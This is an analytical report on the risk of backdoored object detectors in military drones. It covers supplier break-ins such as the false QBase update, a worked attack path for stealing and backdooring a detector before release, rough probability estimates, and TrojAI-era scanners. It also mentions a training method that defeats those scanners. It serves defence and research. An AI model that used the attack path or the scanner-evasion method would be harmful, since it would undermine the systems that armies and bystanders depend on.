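CubePilot regained control the same day and had the false certificates revoked. It told customers not to install any firmware they had downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished checking, and said that earlier downloads were safe. Nobody had claimed responsibility by 27 July, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of “security incident”* (2026). Malicious firmware was a possibility, but TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* noted months later that nobody had ever confirmed a compromise of that kind.

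The Plover's detector runs on the companion computer, so flight-control firmware wouldn't normally contain it. But a customer who downloads a detector from a supplier's website relies on the same web address and certificates. A hijack of a few hours could be enough if it coincided with a release.

### The false update at Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, the German company that supplies Vector drones to Ukraine, suffered the most serious recorded attack on update systems. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, also flies Vector, under the name Falke. Staff plan Vector missions with QBase, a program that runs on computers on the ground. In late October 2026, Quantum Systems discovered attackers inside its systems.

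The company disclosed the attack on 12 November, the same day that the *Financial Times* broke the story. *Der Spiegel* then published most of the technical details. According to its account, as relayed in Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*, the attackers broke into the company's network and placed a program disguised as a legitimate QBase update on an internal server. The server sent this update to computers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, but not directly to any drone.

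Checks revealed the attack by turning up an unscheduled update, but accounts differ on who noticed it first. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* says that security inspections found the package on customers' systems. TecnoAndroid says that the alarm was raised inside the company, and adds that it isn't clear how many customers installed the update. Both could be true, since a customer who found a strange update would probably tell the supplier.

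The Bundeswehr then grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution. Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, a Romanian account of the *Financial Times* report, says the company missed a recent exercise with the army as a result. The grounding was brief, according to ETV Bharat's *German Drone Maker Supplying Ukraine Reports Cyberattack* (2026), and by mid-November the company said the fleet was operational.

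The company itself has confirmed much less than these reports contain.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| "Hostile actors" attacked the company, which noticed in late October | Quantum Systems, in a public statement |
| A malicious file went out through the QBase update server | One unnamed source, describing what the company told customers; also *Der Spiegel* |
| The file reached Bundeswehr servers but no aircraft | *Der Spiegel*; the company says only that operators face no risk |
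| The Bundeswehr grounded the drones | Two unnamed sources and *Der Spiegel*; the defence ministry declined to comment |
| Operations in Ukraine suffered | Nobody; the effect there is unclear |
| Russia was responsible | Press suspicion; Russia denies involvement in such incidents |

Germany's military counterintelligence service, domestic intelligence service and federal office for information security joined the investigation. By 13 November, the prosecutor general in Bamberg had also opened a case against persons unknown (dpa-AFX, *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum*, 2026). Neither the company nor investigators had publicly named a culprit. The domestic intelligence service had warned in July that arms companies supporting Ukraine faced a high risk of Russian cyberattacks and sabotage. Suspicion of Russian involvement is therefore reasonable, but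 a general warning isn't evidence about this attack.

The purpose of the false update is also unclear. TechRadar says it could have let outsiders send instructions to infected installations. If so, the attackers might have been more interested in the mission plans than in the aircraft. A program inside mission-planning software could show an enemy where an army intends to fly, which would be valuable in Ukraine, without making a drone behave oddly.

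Quantum Systems says that the quick response and the nature of the incident left no risk to operators. That may well be right, but the company made the statement while the investigation was still running, and it has a €7 billion valuation and the confidence of several armies to protect. The Bundeswehr evidently wanted to check for itself before flying again. The attackers therefore took a fleet out of service for a time, although nobody has reported that they changed any of the drones. The grounding was the main confirmed or reported effect, though they may not have intended it.

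Of the recorded attacks on drone makers, this one is also the closest to an attack on the Plover's update server. Vector processes images on board, so its models have to reach the aircraft somehow, though no report says that they travel through the QBase server. If the Plover's maker sends out a new detector every three months, an extra update between releases would be noticed as it was in this case. An attacker could avoid that alarm by waiting for the scheduled date and replacing the file just before release. The maker would then need another way to detect the change, such as a digital signature made on a separate machine.

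### No known case of an altered perception model

None of these attacks is known to have changed a perception model's output. The Ultralytics attackers altered a library, the people behind the Hugging Face files mostly added ordinary malicious code, and the intruders at Quantum Systems used mission-planning software. Mithril did change a model's weights, but it was a language model and the company disclosed the change. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on hidden triggers for several years and reported in January 2026 that it had found none in the wild.

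Attackers may not have needed to backdoor vision models, because most of the recorded attackers wanted something they could get more easily. A cryptocurrency miner earns money at once, stolen drone designs are useful even to people who don't understand neural networks, and wrecking 200 workstations stops work the same day. A backdoored detector takes more skill, may not survive the buyer's fine-tuning, and works only if someone can later put the trigger in front of the right camera.

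It is also possible that such attacks have happened and nobody noticed. Every recorded attack left a trace that someone could find without knowing anything about the model, such as a busy processor, a connection to an unknown server or an update on the wrong day. A backdoor leaves no such trace until its trigger appears, and then the model fails to detect an object, such as a truck. To prove sabotage, someone would have to keep the video, notice the missed truck, recover the exact weights the drone was running and find the trigger. An army that loses a drone over enemy territory may have neither the video nor the weights. Even if it found the cause, it would probably keep it secret.

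How much should the empty record reassure anyone? Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance that one backdoored detector is in military use at 10 per cent, and that such a detector would escape public notice 95 per cent of the time. After seeing no reports of one, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5 per cent, which is hardly a change. The result is different for a large campaign. If the question is whether there are twenty such detectors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that all twenty stay hidden is $0.95^{20}$, about 36 per cent. The same calculation then lowers the initial 10 per cent to just under 4.

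The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread tampering, but very weak evidence against a single careful operation. This evidence is strongest for public models, because outsiders can download and test them, and weakest for a detector that one contractor trained for one army, because only the contractor, the army and anyone who has already broken in can examine it.

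## How does a compromised model fit into wider threat analysis?

Nobody has found a backdoored detector in service, so an analyst has to judge the threat from who might attempt such an attack and what else they could do with the same effort. Threat analysts usually ask who would attack, why, with what access, by which path and to what effect. For the Plover, reports of break-ins at arms companies help answer the first three questions, while answers to the last two depend more on the laboratory results.

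### Spies, saboteurs and criminals

In February 2026 Google's threat analysts published an assessment of attacks on the defence industry. According to The Hacker News (2026), they found attacks by activists, criminals and state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and noted that many of the main state sponsors had shown an interest in drones. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* reports that Chinese groups ran the most campaigns and often stayed inside aerospace and defence networks for a long time. Google promotes its own security services for defence organisations in *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

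Most of what Google describes is espionage. A Russian group sent drone operators in Ukraine a questionnaire. The group also copied the website of a Ukrainian military AI company to spread malware that steals logins. Another suspected Russian group disguised malware as an update for Kropyva, a Ukrainian combat control system. An Iranian group ran fake job portals, some in the name of drone makers. A group linked to China broke into an American research institution in 2023 and hooked its malware into the upgrade process of REDCap, a piece of research software.

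None of these groups is known to have changed a perception model. A spy has good reason not to, because someone may notice a change, whereas a stolen copy is useful immediately. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, measured how much such a copy helps an attacker who wants to fool the model without altering it. The small image classifier they tested was right 73 per cent of the time. An attacker with the exact weights cut this to 8 per cent, and one with neither the weights nor the training data cut it to 18 per cent. Stealing the model therefore helped, but in this simple test the attacker did nearly as well without it.

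Preparing for wartime sabotage is a better motive for tampering. Google's Luke McNamara told Help Net Security that one strategic goal is to degrade a country's ability to increase weapons production in a war. Malware that stops a factory would do that. An altered detector would let the factory deliver its drones on time, but the drones would then perform poorly.

States have shown this kind of patience in attacks on suppliers before. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how attackers changed the code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment and firewalls. One change added a password that looked like a programmer's leftover debugging text, and it went unnoticed for two years. The other weakened the random numbers used in encryption so that the attackers could read protected traffic. Analysts have attributed the operation to China. It is a good precedent for waiting but an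 imperfect one for backdoored detectors, because the Juniper changes could have supplied intelligence all along, whereas a dormant backdoor in a detector gives its owner nothing until it is triggered.

Criminals have less use for a compromised model, and they already make money from manufacturers through ransomware, which has hit that sector more than any other for several years. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writes that criminal groups now sell data poisoning as a service, but he supports this with surveys and web articles rather than a documented sale. He is more persuasive when he argues that mere suspicion of poisoning may lead commanders to slow down or abandon an AI tool. A criminal who had broken into the Plover's maker could therefore demand money by claiming to have altered the detector, without having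 done so, and the maker would struggle to disprove the claim.

Hershkovitz also distinguishes two kinds of insider. Employees with a grievance tend to cause conspicuous damage, while those recruited by a foreign service or a competitor are more likely to plant something subtle. He is reasonably more worried about recruited insiders, since they combine a labeller's or an engineer's access with a state's patience.

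He argues that the barriers to entry are low, because a few hundred altered samples can change a model's behaviour. That is true of some models, and his example is a language model. The claim is weaker for object detectors, since the original BadDet attack needed triggered objects in more than half of the training pictures. Two of his four "real-world" cases were research demonstrations, and none of the four involved a drone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cites research in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but it doesn't explain what counted as poisoning. Altering some data somewhere is probably common, but it is much harder to alter data so that one army's detector fails on command, and the figure provides almost no evidence about that.

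### ATT&CK, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

Security teams use shared catalogues to describe attacks, so that analysts who see the same break-in give its steps the same names. The best known is ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE. It lists tactics, which are an intruder's goals at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and techniques, which are the ways intruders achieve them. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as grounded in real-world observations. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October edition contains 227 techniques for ordinary computer networks and 78 for industrial control systems, such as those that run a pipeline. It also profiles 182 groups, so an analyst can look up who has used a technique before.

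MITRE's ATLAS has the same layout but covers attacks on AI systems. It is much smaller. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies that September. Some entries come from research, so an entry doesn't mean that anybody has attacked a real system that way. MITRE now grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Feasible means it has worked in a research setting, and realized means attackers have used it.

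PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists "Poison AI Model", the entry for changing a model's weights or interfering with its training, as only demonstrated. It lists "AI Supply Chain Compromise" as realized, but MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines this to include hardware, data and software as well as models, so the cryptocurrency miner in the Ultralytics library would qualify. The "realized" grade is therefore not proof that someone has used a backdoored detector.

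NIST's taxonomy (an earlier edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) covers what happens to the model. It sorts attacks largely by their goal, such as making a model useless (availability), making it give wrong answers (integrity) or extracting private data. The Australian Signals Directorate, which matches its own advice to NIST's codes, lists model poisoning under three of them, one each for availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. A backdoor that hides trucks belongs under integrity, and also under supply chain if it arrived in a supplier's file. The taxonomy does not cover how the attacker got the supplier's password.

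### A stolen account and a missed truck

Suppose the Plover's maker buys its pretrained detector from a small company, and an engineer there applies for a fake job. The application form installs malware that steals her password. The attackers log in as her, find the server that holds finished models and copy the detector. They train a backdoor into the copy on their own machines, then replace the original with it just before a release. The Plover's maker downloads the file, fine-tunes it, tests it and installs it on the fleet. Eight months later, a truck carrying the trigger drives under a Plover, and the operator sees no box around it.

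| Step | Closest entry | Ordinary intrusion or machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| A fake job form steals a password | Phishing (ATT&CK) | Ordinary |
| The attackers log in as the engineer | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Ordinary |
| They find and copy the detector | Discovery and Exfiltration (ATT&CK) | Ordinary |
| They train a backdoor into the copy | Poison AI Model (ATLAS); model poisoning (NIST) | Machine learning |
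| They replace the file before release | Supply Chain Compromise (ATT&CK); AI Supply Chain Compromise (ATLAS) | Ordinary method, unusual contents |
| The maker fine-tunes, tests and installs it | None, because the victim does this | Machine learning |
| A marked truck passes under the camera | Insert Backdoor Trigger (ATLAS); backdoor poisoning (NIST) | Machine learning |
| The detector misses the truck | Loss of integrity (NIST) | Machine learning |

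The supplier's security team has several chances to stop this attack with tools it already owns. It might notice a login from an unusual location, a large download at night or a release file whose fingerprint has changed since the final test. After the file leaves the supplier, the remaining steps may produce nothing that a network monitor would flag. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line against many, and probably most, attacks of this kind. The table supports that assessment for this path.

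Other attack paths involve less conventional intrusion. MITRE's *Data* entry covers an attacker who changes labels at an outside labelling service, which may require breaking in or only having a job there. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers someone who uploads a tampered model to a public hub and waits for others to download it. The uploader doesn't break into any system, so ATT&CK offers little help and there is no unusual login to detect, but the uploader can't control who downloads the model.

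A drone maker that wants to rehearse the invented case will have to write most of the exercise itself, because the first AI attack scenarios that MITRE (2026) prepared for defenders to practise on involved malicious instructions to office chatbots. MITRE's Attack Flow tool would help to map the attack path. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describe it as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected steps. McNamara advises defenders to stop treating ATT&CK as a checklist and to build a profile of the groups that attack their own sector. The Plover's maker would therefore start with fake recruiters and copied websites, which drone companies already face.

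### Cheaper ways to hide a truck

An attacker who wants to get a truck past a drone has options other than compromising its vision model, and most of them are simpler. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They studied evasion rather than tampering with the model, but the argument applies to both.

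Their main field test used a Jeep, a camera drone and printed patterns designed to confuse three object detectors. When they added the patterns digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out. They estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft actually watch. They also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would still let the vehicle appear about once every 3.3 seconds. That calculation wrongly treats frames as independent, so it probably makes the defender's position look better than it is.

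In a second test, Zhang and colleagues simulated small, cheap metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and the detector's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained the detector on such images, it scored 56 per cent. They suggest that a software update against a known attack can reach the field within hours, although developing the countermeasure may take days or weeks.

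The table below compares the main options for defeating a drone like the Plover. The entries are rough judgements, and individual cases vary a good deal.

| Attack | Cost | Access needed | Delay | Repeatability | Deniability | Reach across a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Low to moderate | Radio range | None | High until the drone can fly without a link | Low, since the transmitter gives itself away | Drones in range |
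| Navigation spoofing | Moderate | Radio range | None | High against simple receivers | Low to moderate | Receivers in range |
| Decoys and camouflage | Low | The target itself | Hours or days | High until the enemy learns to recognise them | Rarely matters in war | Any drone that looks |
| Evasion pattern | Low to print, more to design | The target, and ideally a similar model | Weeks | Good until retraining | Moderate | Drones with similar models, at short range |
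| Ordinary malware | Varies widely | A network or update route | Days to months | Poor after discovery | Fairly high | Every machine that installs it |
| Tampered model | High if it has to be reliable | A supplier, the maker or a public hub | Months or years | Poor after discovery | High while it looks like a normal miss | Every copy, wherever the trigger appears |

A tampered model compares poorly with other attacks in the first four columns. An attacker can use a jammer the same day. A net over a truck hides it from both the detector and the operator, whereas a backdoor does not deceive an operator who is watching the raw video. A state that controls a scarce component could simply withhold it. Wyatt cites a warning that an adversary could restrict Western access to advanced chips, which would halt production of some drones.

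The tampered model is easier to deny and has greater reach. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* describes the change to the system as persistent, so the attacker needs no continuing connection. A missed truck also looks like an ordinary error, whereas a dead radio channel immediately alerts the army to a nearby enemy. Deniability is limited, though, because the altered file stays on every aircraft, and investigators who find it may be able to trace it back through the supplier's server logs.

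A widespread backdoor can also cause problems for the attacker. A backdoor in popular public weights would end up in the products of neutral countries and allies, and perhaps in the attacker's own drones. The attacker would know the trigger, but others might later discover it. Lohn recommends that the United States open international talks on which shared resources governments should leave alone. The risk to attackers themselves is one reason more than one side might be interested in such talks.

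### An estimate with invented numbers

A tampered model has to succeed at several steps in a row, and multiplying the chances shows how quickly they shrink. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting into a position to alter a detector that the Plover's maker might use. If that works, there is a 50 per cent chance that the maker adopts this detector, then a 60 per cent chance that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, a 50 per cent chance that someone gets the trigger in front of the right camera, and a 50 per cent chance that the missed truck makes any useful difference. Then

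$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0075$$

or 0.75 per cent, about one chance in 133. All five numbers are invented. There are few real ones to use: *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) claimed to be the first work to discuss quantifying such risks from both an organisational and a design perspective.

Since the numbers are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result. The most important guesses are therefore the ones that could be furthest wrong. The next table varies one guess at a time across a range, also invented, and keeps the others fixed.

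| Step | Guess | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.075% to 3.75% |
| Adoption | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.15% to 1.35% |
| Surviving fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.95 | 0.25% to 1.19% |
| Showing the trigger | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.15% to 1.35% |
| Useful effect | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.15% to 1.35% |

Access affects the estimate most because it is the guess with the widest range. The result runs from one in 500,000 if every guess is at its lowest to 35 per cent if every guess is at its highest. That range is too wide to base a budget on, but the estimate shows where better information would help. Only the guess about fine-tuning has much laboratory evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from traffic signs.

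The guesses are also likely to be correlated. A state with the staff to break into a supplier probably also has people who can make a robust backdoor, and agents or soldiers who can put a mark on a truck. If the chance of access stays at 10 per cent but each later step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 6.6 per cent, almost nine times the first estimate.

The attack path also affects the probability of success. An intruder on the maker's own server can alter the detector after fine-tuning, so adoption and survival are close to certain, and the probability becomes the chance of access multiplied by 0.25. In this example, breaking into the maker is more likely to succeed than going through the supplier whenever the chance of access exceeds 3 per cent, since $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.03$. A state can also try more than once, and twenty independent attempts against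 twenty different makers, each with a 0.75 per cent chance of success, would give about a 14 per cent chance of at least one success.

### When the whole fleet fails together

The estimate so far covers one Plover on one flight, but an army might send up forty on the morning of an attack. Access, adoption and survival concern the model file and have a combined chance of 3 per cent. The trigger and the useful effect concern each flight and have a combined chance of 25 per cent.

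If each Plover had a detector from a different source, the forty risks would be independent. The army could expect 0.3 failures on average, with a 26 per cent chance of at least one and practically no chance of ten or more.

If all forty share one detector, the average is still 0.3 failures, but the failures happen together. There is a 97 per cent chance that the model is clean and nothing happens, and a 3 per cent chance that it is compromised and about ten of the forty drones fail on the same morning. The overall chance of ten or more failures is about 1.7 per cent. If the enemy also puts a good trigger on every truck, the flights are no longer independent either, and all forty drones may miss every truck.

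An army can cope with one drone that misses one truck, because a neighbouring drone or a soldier will probably see it. If ten drones along the same road all fail, they leave a gap in coverage. For an attacker who needs such a gap, a detector shared across the fleet is worth compromising, while any one of forty separate detectors is not. An assessment based only on the average miss rate would overlook this difference and rate the two arrangements as equally risky. However, forty separately sourced detectors would be expensive, and forty suppliers would give an attacker many more places to get in.

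### How likely is it that anyone would bother?

Sceptics can argue that compromising a model costs too much for its chance of success. At a 0.75 per cent chance, an operation that costs $1 million must promise a gain of more than $133 million to be worthwhile, while a jammer with an even chance of success only has to be worth twice its cost. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that attacks from academic papers may fail in real operations, and that for someone who already has access to a system, ordinary cyber attacks on its AI are often more practical than mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an intruder who can feed altered data to a model is already inside the network and can do more destructive things there. The recorded attacks also support the sceptics.

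Their case has a gap, however. RAND's point about intruders applies to someone inside the army's network or on the Plover's update server, but not to someone who publishes a model on a hub, or who has broken into a supplier three steps away and can't reach the army by any other route. Lohn and Hershkovitz are mostly concerned with attackers in that position. Both argue that a compromised shared resource can reach systems the attacker could never enter directly, and Hershkovitz adds that a dormant fault lets a state put an effect in place before a crisis.

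The attack also takes less effort for a state that already has access to the supplier's network. Chinese groups have spent long periods inside defence networks to steal designs. If such a group is already inside the network of the Plover's supplier, the probability of access rises from 10 to 100 per cent, and the overall estimate rises from 0.75 to 7.5 per cent. The attack would then take a machine-learning team a few more months. The greater deterrent is the risk of losing a good source of intelligence, because an altered file may expose the group.

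That risk pushes a careful state to wait until war is close, but if it waits too long it may miss the last model update before the war. A backdoor planted early may be lost when the maker changes its base model. Jamming avoids both problems because it doesn't require altering the model.

The sceptics seem to be right about most drones most of the time. In Ukraine both sides already know they are at war, so they have little reason to be subtle, and someone who wants to hide a truck will use a net. The sceptics' argument is weakest when going unnoticed matters more to the attacker than being sure the attack will work. In the first hours of an invasion, jamming the border drones would itself raise the alarm, while a column of trucks that no detector reports might gain an hour. A state might well pay millions for a small chance of gaining that hour, especially if it could use the same break-in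 to steal the drone's designs while it waited.

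## Can a buyer tell whether a model has been tampered with?

Specialised tests can catch some backdoored models, but none can prove that a model is clean. If tampering is rare, most alarms will be false. The best evidence comes from TrojAI, the research programme on hidden triggers that IARPA announced in 2019. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) gives an example of what the agency feared, a model that tells soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a certain insignia as a civilian.

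### How TrojAI worked

Much like the Plover's maker, TrojAI's researchers had a finished model from someone else and could not see how it had been trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme as a series of contests. Evaluators at NIST and other institutions trained the models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Competing research teams then wrote scanners, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. The evaluators produced 19,264 models in 27 collections, including traffic-sign classifiers, malware filters and language models.

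In the first round, in June 2020, the teams received 1,000 practice models and were told which had backdoors. NIST kept another 100 hidden for the test, and 100 more to check whether a team had tuned its scanner to the test set. Teams submitted their scanners and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection, so the teams could not study the hidden models by hand. NIST then published the scores. In later rounds, teams received fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

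For the early image-classification rounds, the evaluators pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used coloured polygons as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could delete a box, move it, change its label or add a false one. One example made a detector miss one zebra but still find the rest of the herd. An attacker would want to hide a truck in the same way.

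A scanner can score well without detecting backdoors if the backdoored models are less accurate than the clean ones. The evaluators therefore rejected models that weren't accurate enough. They also tried to make the models resistant to evasion attacks, which a scanner can mistake for backdoors. False alarms still remained a major problem throughout the programme.

The main measure in later rounds was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. The programme's first measure penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities. AUC avoids that problem, but a buyer can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

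### Looking for odd weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model on any pictures. A team first collects many models of a similar design, some clean and some backdoored. For each layer of each model, it calculates summary figures such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these figures to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones. To check a new model, the team calculates the same figures and feeds them to the classifier.

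The simplest version skips the summaries and uses the weights themselves. If $\theta$ is the list of weights in the suspect model, the probability of a backdoor is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\theta + b)}}$$

where the numbers $w$ and $b$ come from training on the labelled models. A positive entry in $w$ means that a high value for that weight is suspicious.

This comparison assumes that a given position in the list means the same thing in every model, but neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the output. Sorting the weights by size makes the list the same whatever order the neurons are in. For handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one group of street-scene classifiers, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting also discards useful information about position.

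Weight analysis is easier when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, because a team can subtract the public weights and look for anything odd in the difference. This would suit the Plover's maker, whose supplier probably started from public YOLO weights, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in those weights.

The method is fast once the classifier exists. One team needed about ten minutes for a whole round of small malware filters. Building the collection of labelled models takes the most work, because the Plover's maker would have to train dozens or hundreds of detectors, half of them with backdoors, and guess which kinds of backdoor an attacker might use. The method also gives only a probability, with no trigger to show the supplier.

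Larger models make weight analysis harder. Reese and colleagues explain that a big network has more spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any one standing out. A network that needs all its capacity for its normal task has less room for a hidden backdoor. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They advise caution about that trend because a larger model also yields more figures to analyse, which requires more labelled examples. On this reasoning, the small detectors on drones should be among the easier cases.

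### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. It starts with clean pictures and a suspected target, such as the label "car", and searches for a small patch that makes the model give that label to all of them. In a common form of the method, the search looks for a mask $m$, which sets where the patch goes, and a pattern $p$, which sets its colours, that minimise

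$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\,t\big)+\mu\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ clean pictures, $f$ is the model, $t$ is the target label, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is low when the model gives the patched pictures the target label. The second term penalises large patches, and $\mu$ sets the strength of that penalty.

The scanner starts with a random patch and calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would alter the model's output. It uses the gradient to adjust the patch, repeats this many times, and then does the same for every other label. In a clean model, it usually takes a large patch to make the model label trucks as cars. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the scanner tries that patch on more pictures and flags the model if the patch works reliably.

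The method needs some clean pictures, a lot of computing time and a version of the model that lets the tester compute gradients. The Plover's maker has such a version, but an army that receives only the compiled file for the onboard chip probably doesn't.

Object detectors take more work to scan because a model with COCO's 80 classes has $80 \times 79 = 6{,}320$ ways to turn one class into another, and each picture contains many candidate boxes. In the first object-detection round, the time limit was ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. One of the teams built ODSCAN, a scanner that takes a few hundred seconds. It first selects the most suspicious pairs of classes, then searches only for polygon-shaped patches and concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly. On 594 detectors from two rounds, its average accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 61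 per cent for scanners that the team adapted from image classification.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid with this method, because the search can often find a patch that works more than half the time even on a clean detector. On a backdoored one, it may recover only a rough copy of the trigger, which works 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The success rate alone can't separate these cases, so ODSCAN also compares how confident the model is in each box.

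Trigger inversion also relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same in every picture. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many such tools work against a reusable patch but work poorly when the trigger changes with each picture or the attacker has edited the weights directly. An attacker can also train the model to resist trigger inversion. One group within TrojAI designed a training method for this called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to pictures close to a triggered one, so that following the gradients no longer leads to the trigger. The group reported that GRASP defeated gradient-based scanners without weakening the backdoor.

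### How well the scanners did

In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best trigger-inversion scanners had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. Their weakest competitor scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so the choice of scanner mattered greatly. The table gives the best reported AUC for both methods in the next three vision rounds.

| Round | Practice models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
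|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two object-detection rounds differed mainly in variety. The 2022 round used one dataset and two detector designs, so the practice models used to train a classifier were almost the same as the test models. The 2023 round mixed datasets and designs, and the score of the simple classifier that works directly on the weights fell from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing. A buyer's situation is more like the 2023 round, because suppliers don't all use the same dataset.

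Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew. They also found that a technique that worked for one kind of AI often failed for another, and that moving it to a new field took the teams a lot of work. This was true even between two vision tasks, where a scanner that analysed gradients scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.51 on the 2023 object detectors. Techniques transferred better between closely related tasks. A scanner for simulated agents that cross a grid of lava scored 0.99 on that game and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a randomised version of it.

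For today's largest language models, they call the traditional methods of detecting tampering obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Two teams got perfect scores in a language-model round, but its hidden test set had only 12 models. The difficulty matters to a drone maker that plans to replace its compact object detector with a large model that handles both images and text.

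### Backdoors that nobody planted

A scanner can also find a real trigger in a model that no one has tampered with. Models learn shortcuts from their training data. In TrojAI's example, a classifier links cows with grass because most cows in its pictures stood in fields. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. IARPA's researchers call these faults natural Trojans.

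Natural triggers are a major source of false alarms. Suppose a face-recognition model is trained to recognise two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch showing Brian's nose will make the model label Alex as Brian, and a trigger-inversion scanner will find that patch. Ex-Ray, another tool from the programme, checks for this by identifying the internal features that separate two classes in clean pictures and comparing them with the features in the suspected trigger. If they largely match, it classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

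An alarm is therefore poor evidence that a supplier has sabotaged a model. But the Plover's maker may still want to reject the model, since an enemy who finds a natural trigger can use it to hide a truck without tampering with the model.

### A newer test for object detectors

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, describe DistScan, a test from August 2026 that examines a detector's raw predictions, before software discards the duplicate boxes, and doesn't look for a trigger. In a clean detector, the mix of classes among these predictions roughly follows the mix in the training data. If trucks made up 10 per cent of the labelled objects, about 10 per cent of the raw predictions should be trucks. The researchers found that backdoor training shifts this mix, even on pictures without a trigger.

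To run the test, a buyer feeds the detector a set of clean pictures, counts the raw predictions in each class and converts the counts to shares, $B$. The buyer then compares these with the shares in the training data, $R$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_c B_c\log\frac{B_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c R_c\log\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{B_c+R_c}{2}$$

The sums run over all classes $c$. $D$ is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The test flags the model if $D$ exceeds a chosen threshold. The buyer needs the raw predictions and the class counts of the training data, but not the model's weights.

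The main experiment covered 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on the public datasets COCO and PASCAL VOC. Of these, 216 were backdoored. All three attacks affected the whole scene. One made the detector miss every object, one made it give every object the same false label, and one made it fill the picture with objects that weren't there. DistScan classified 96.99 per cent of the models correctly on average.

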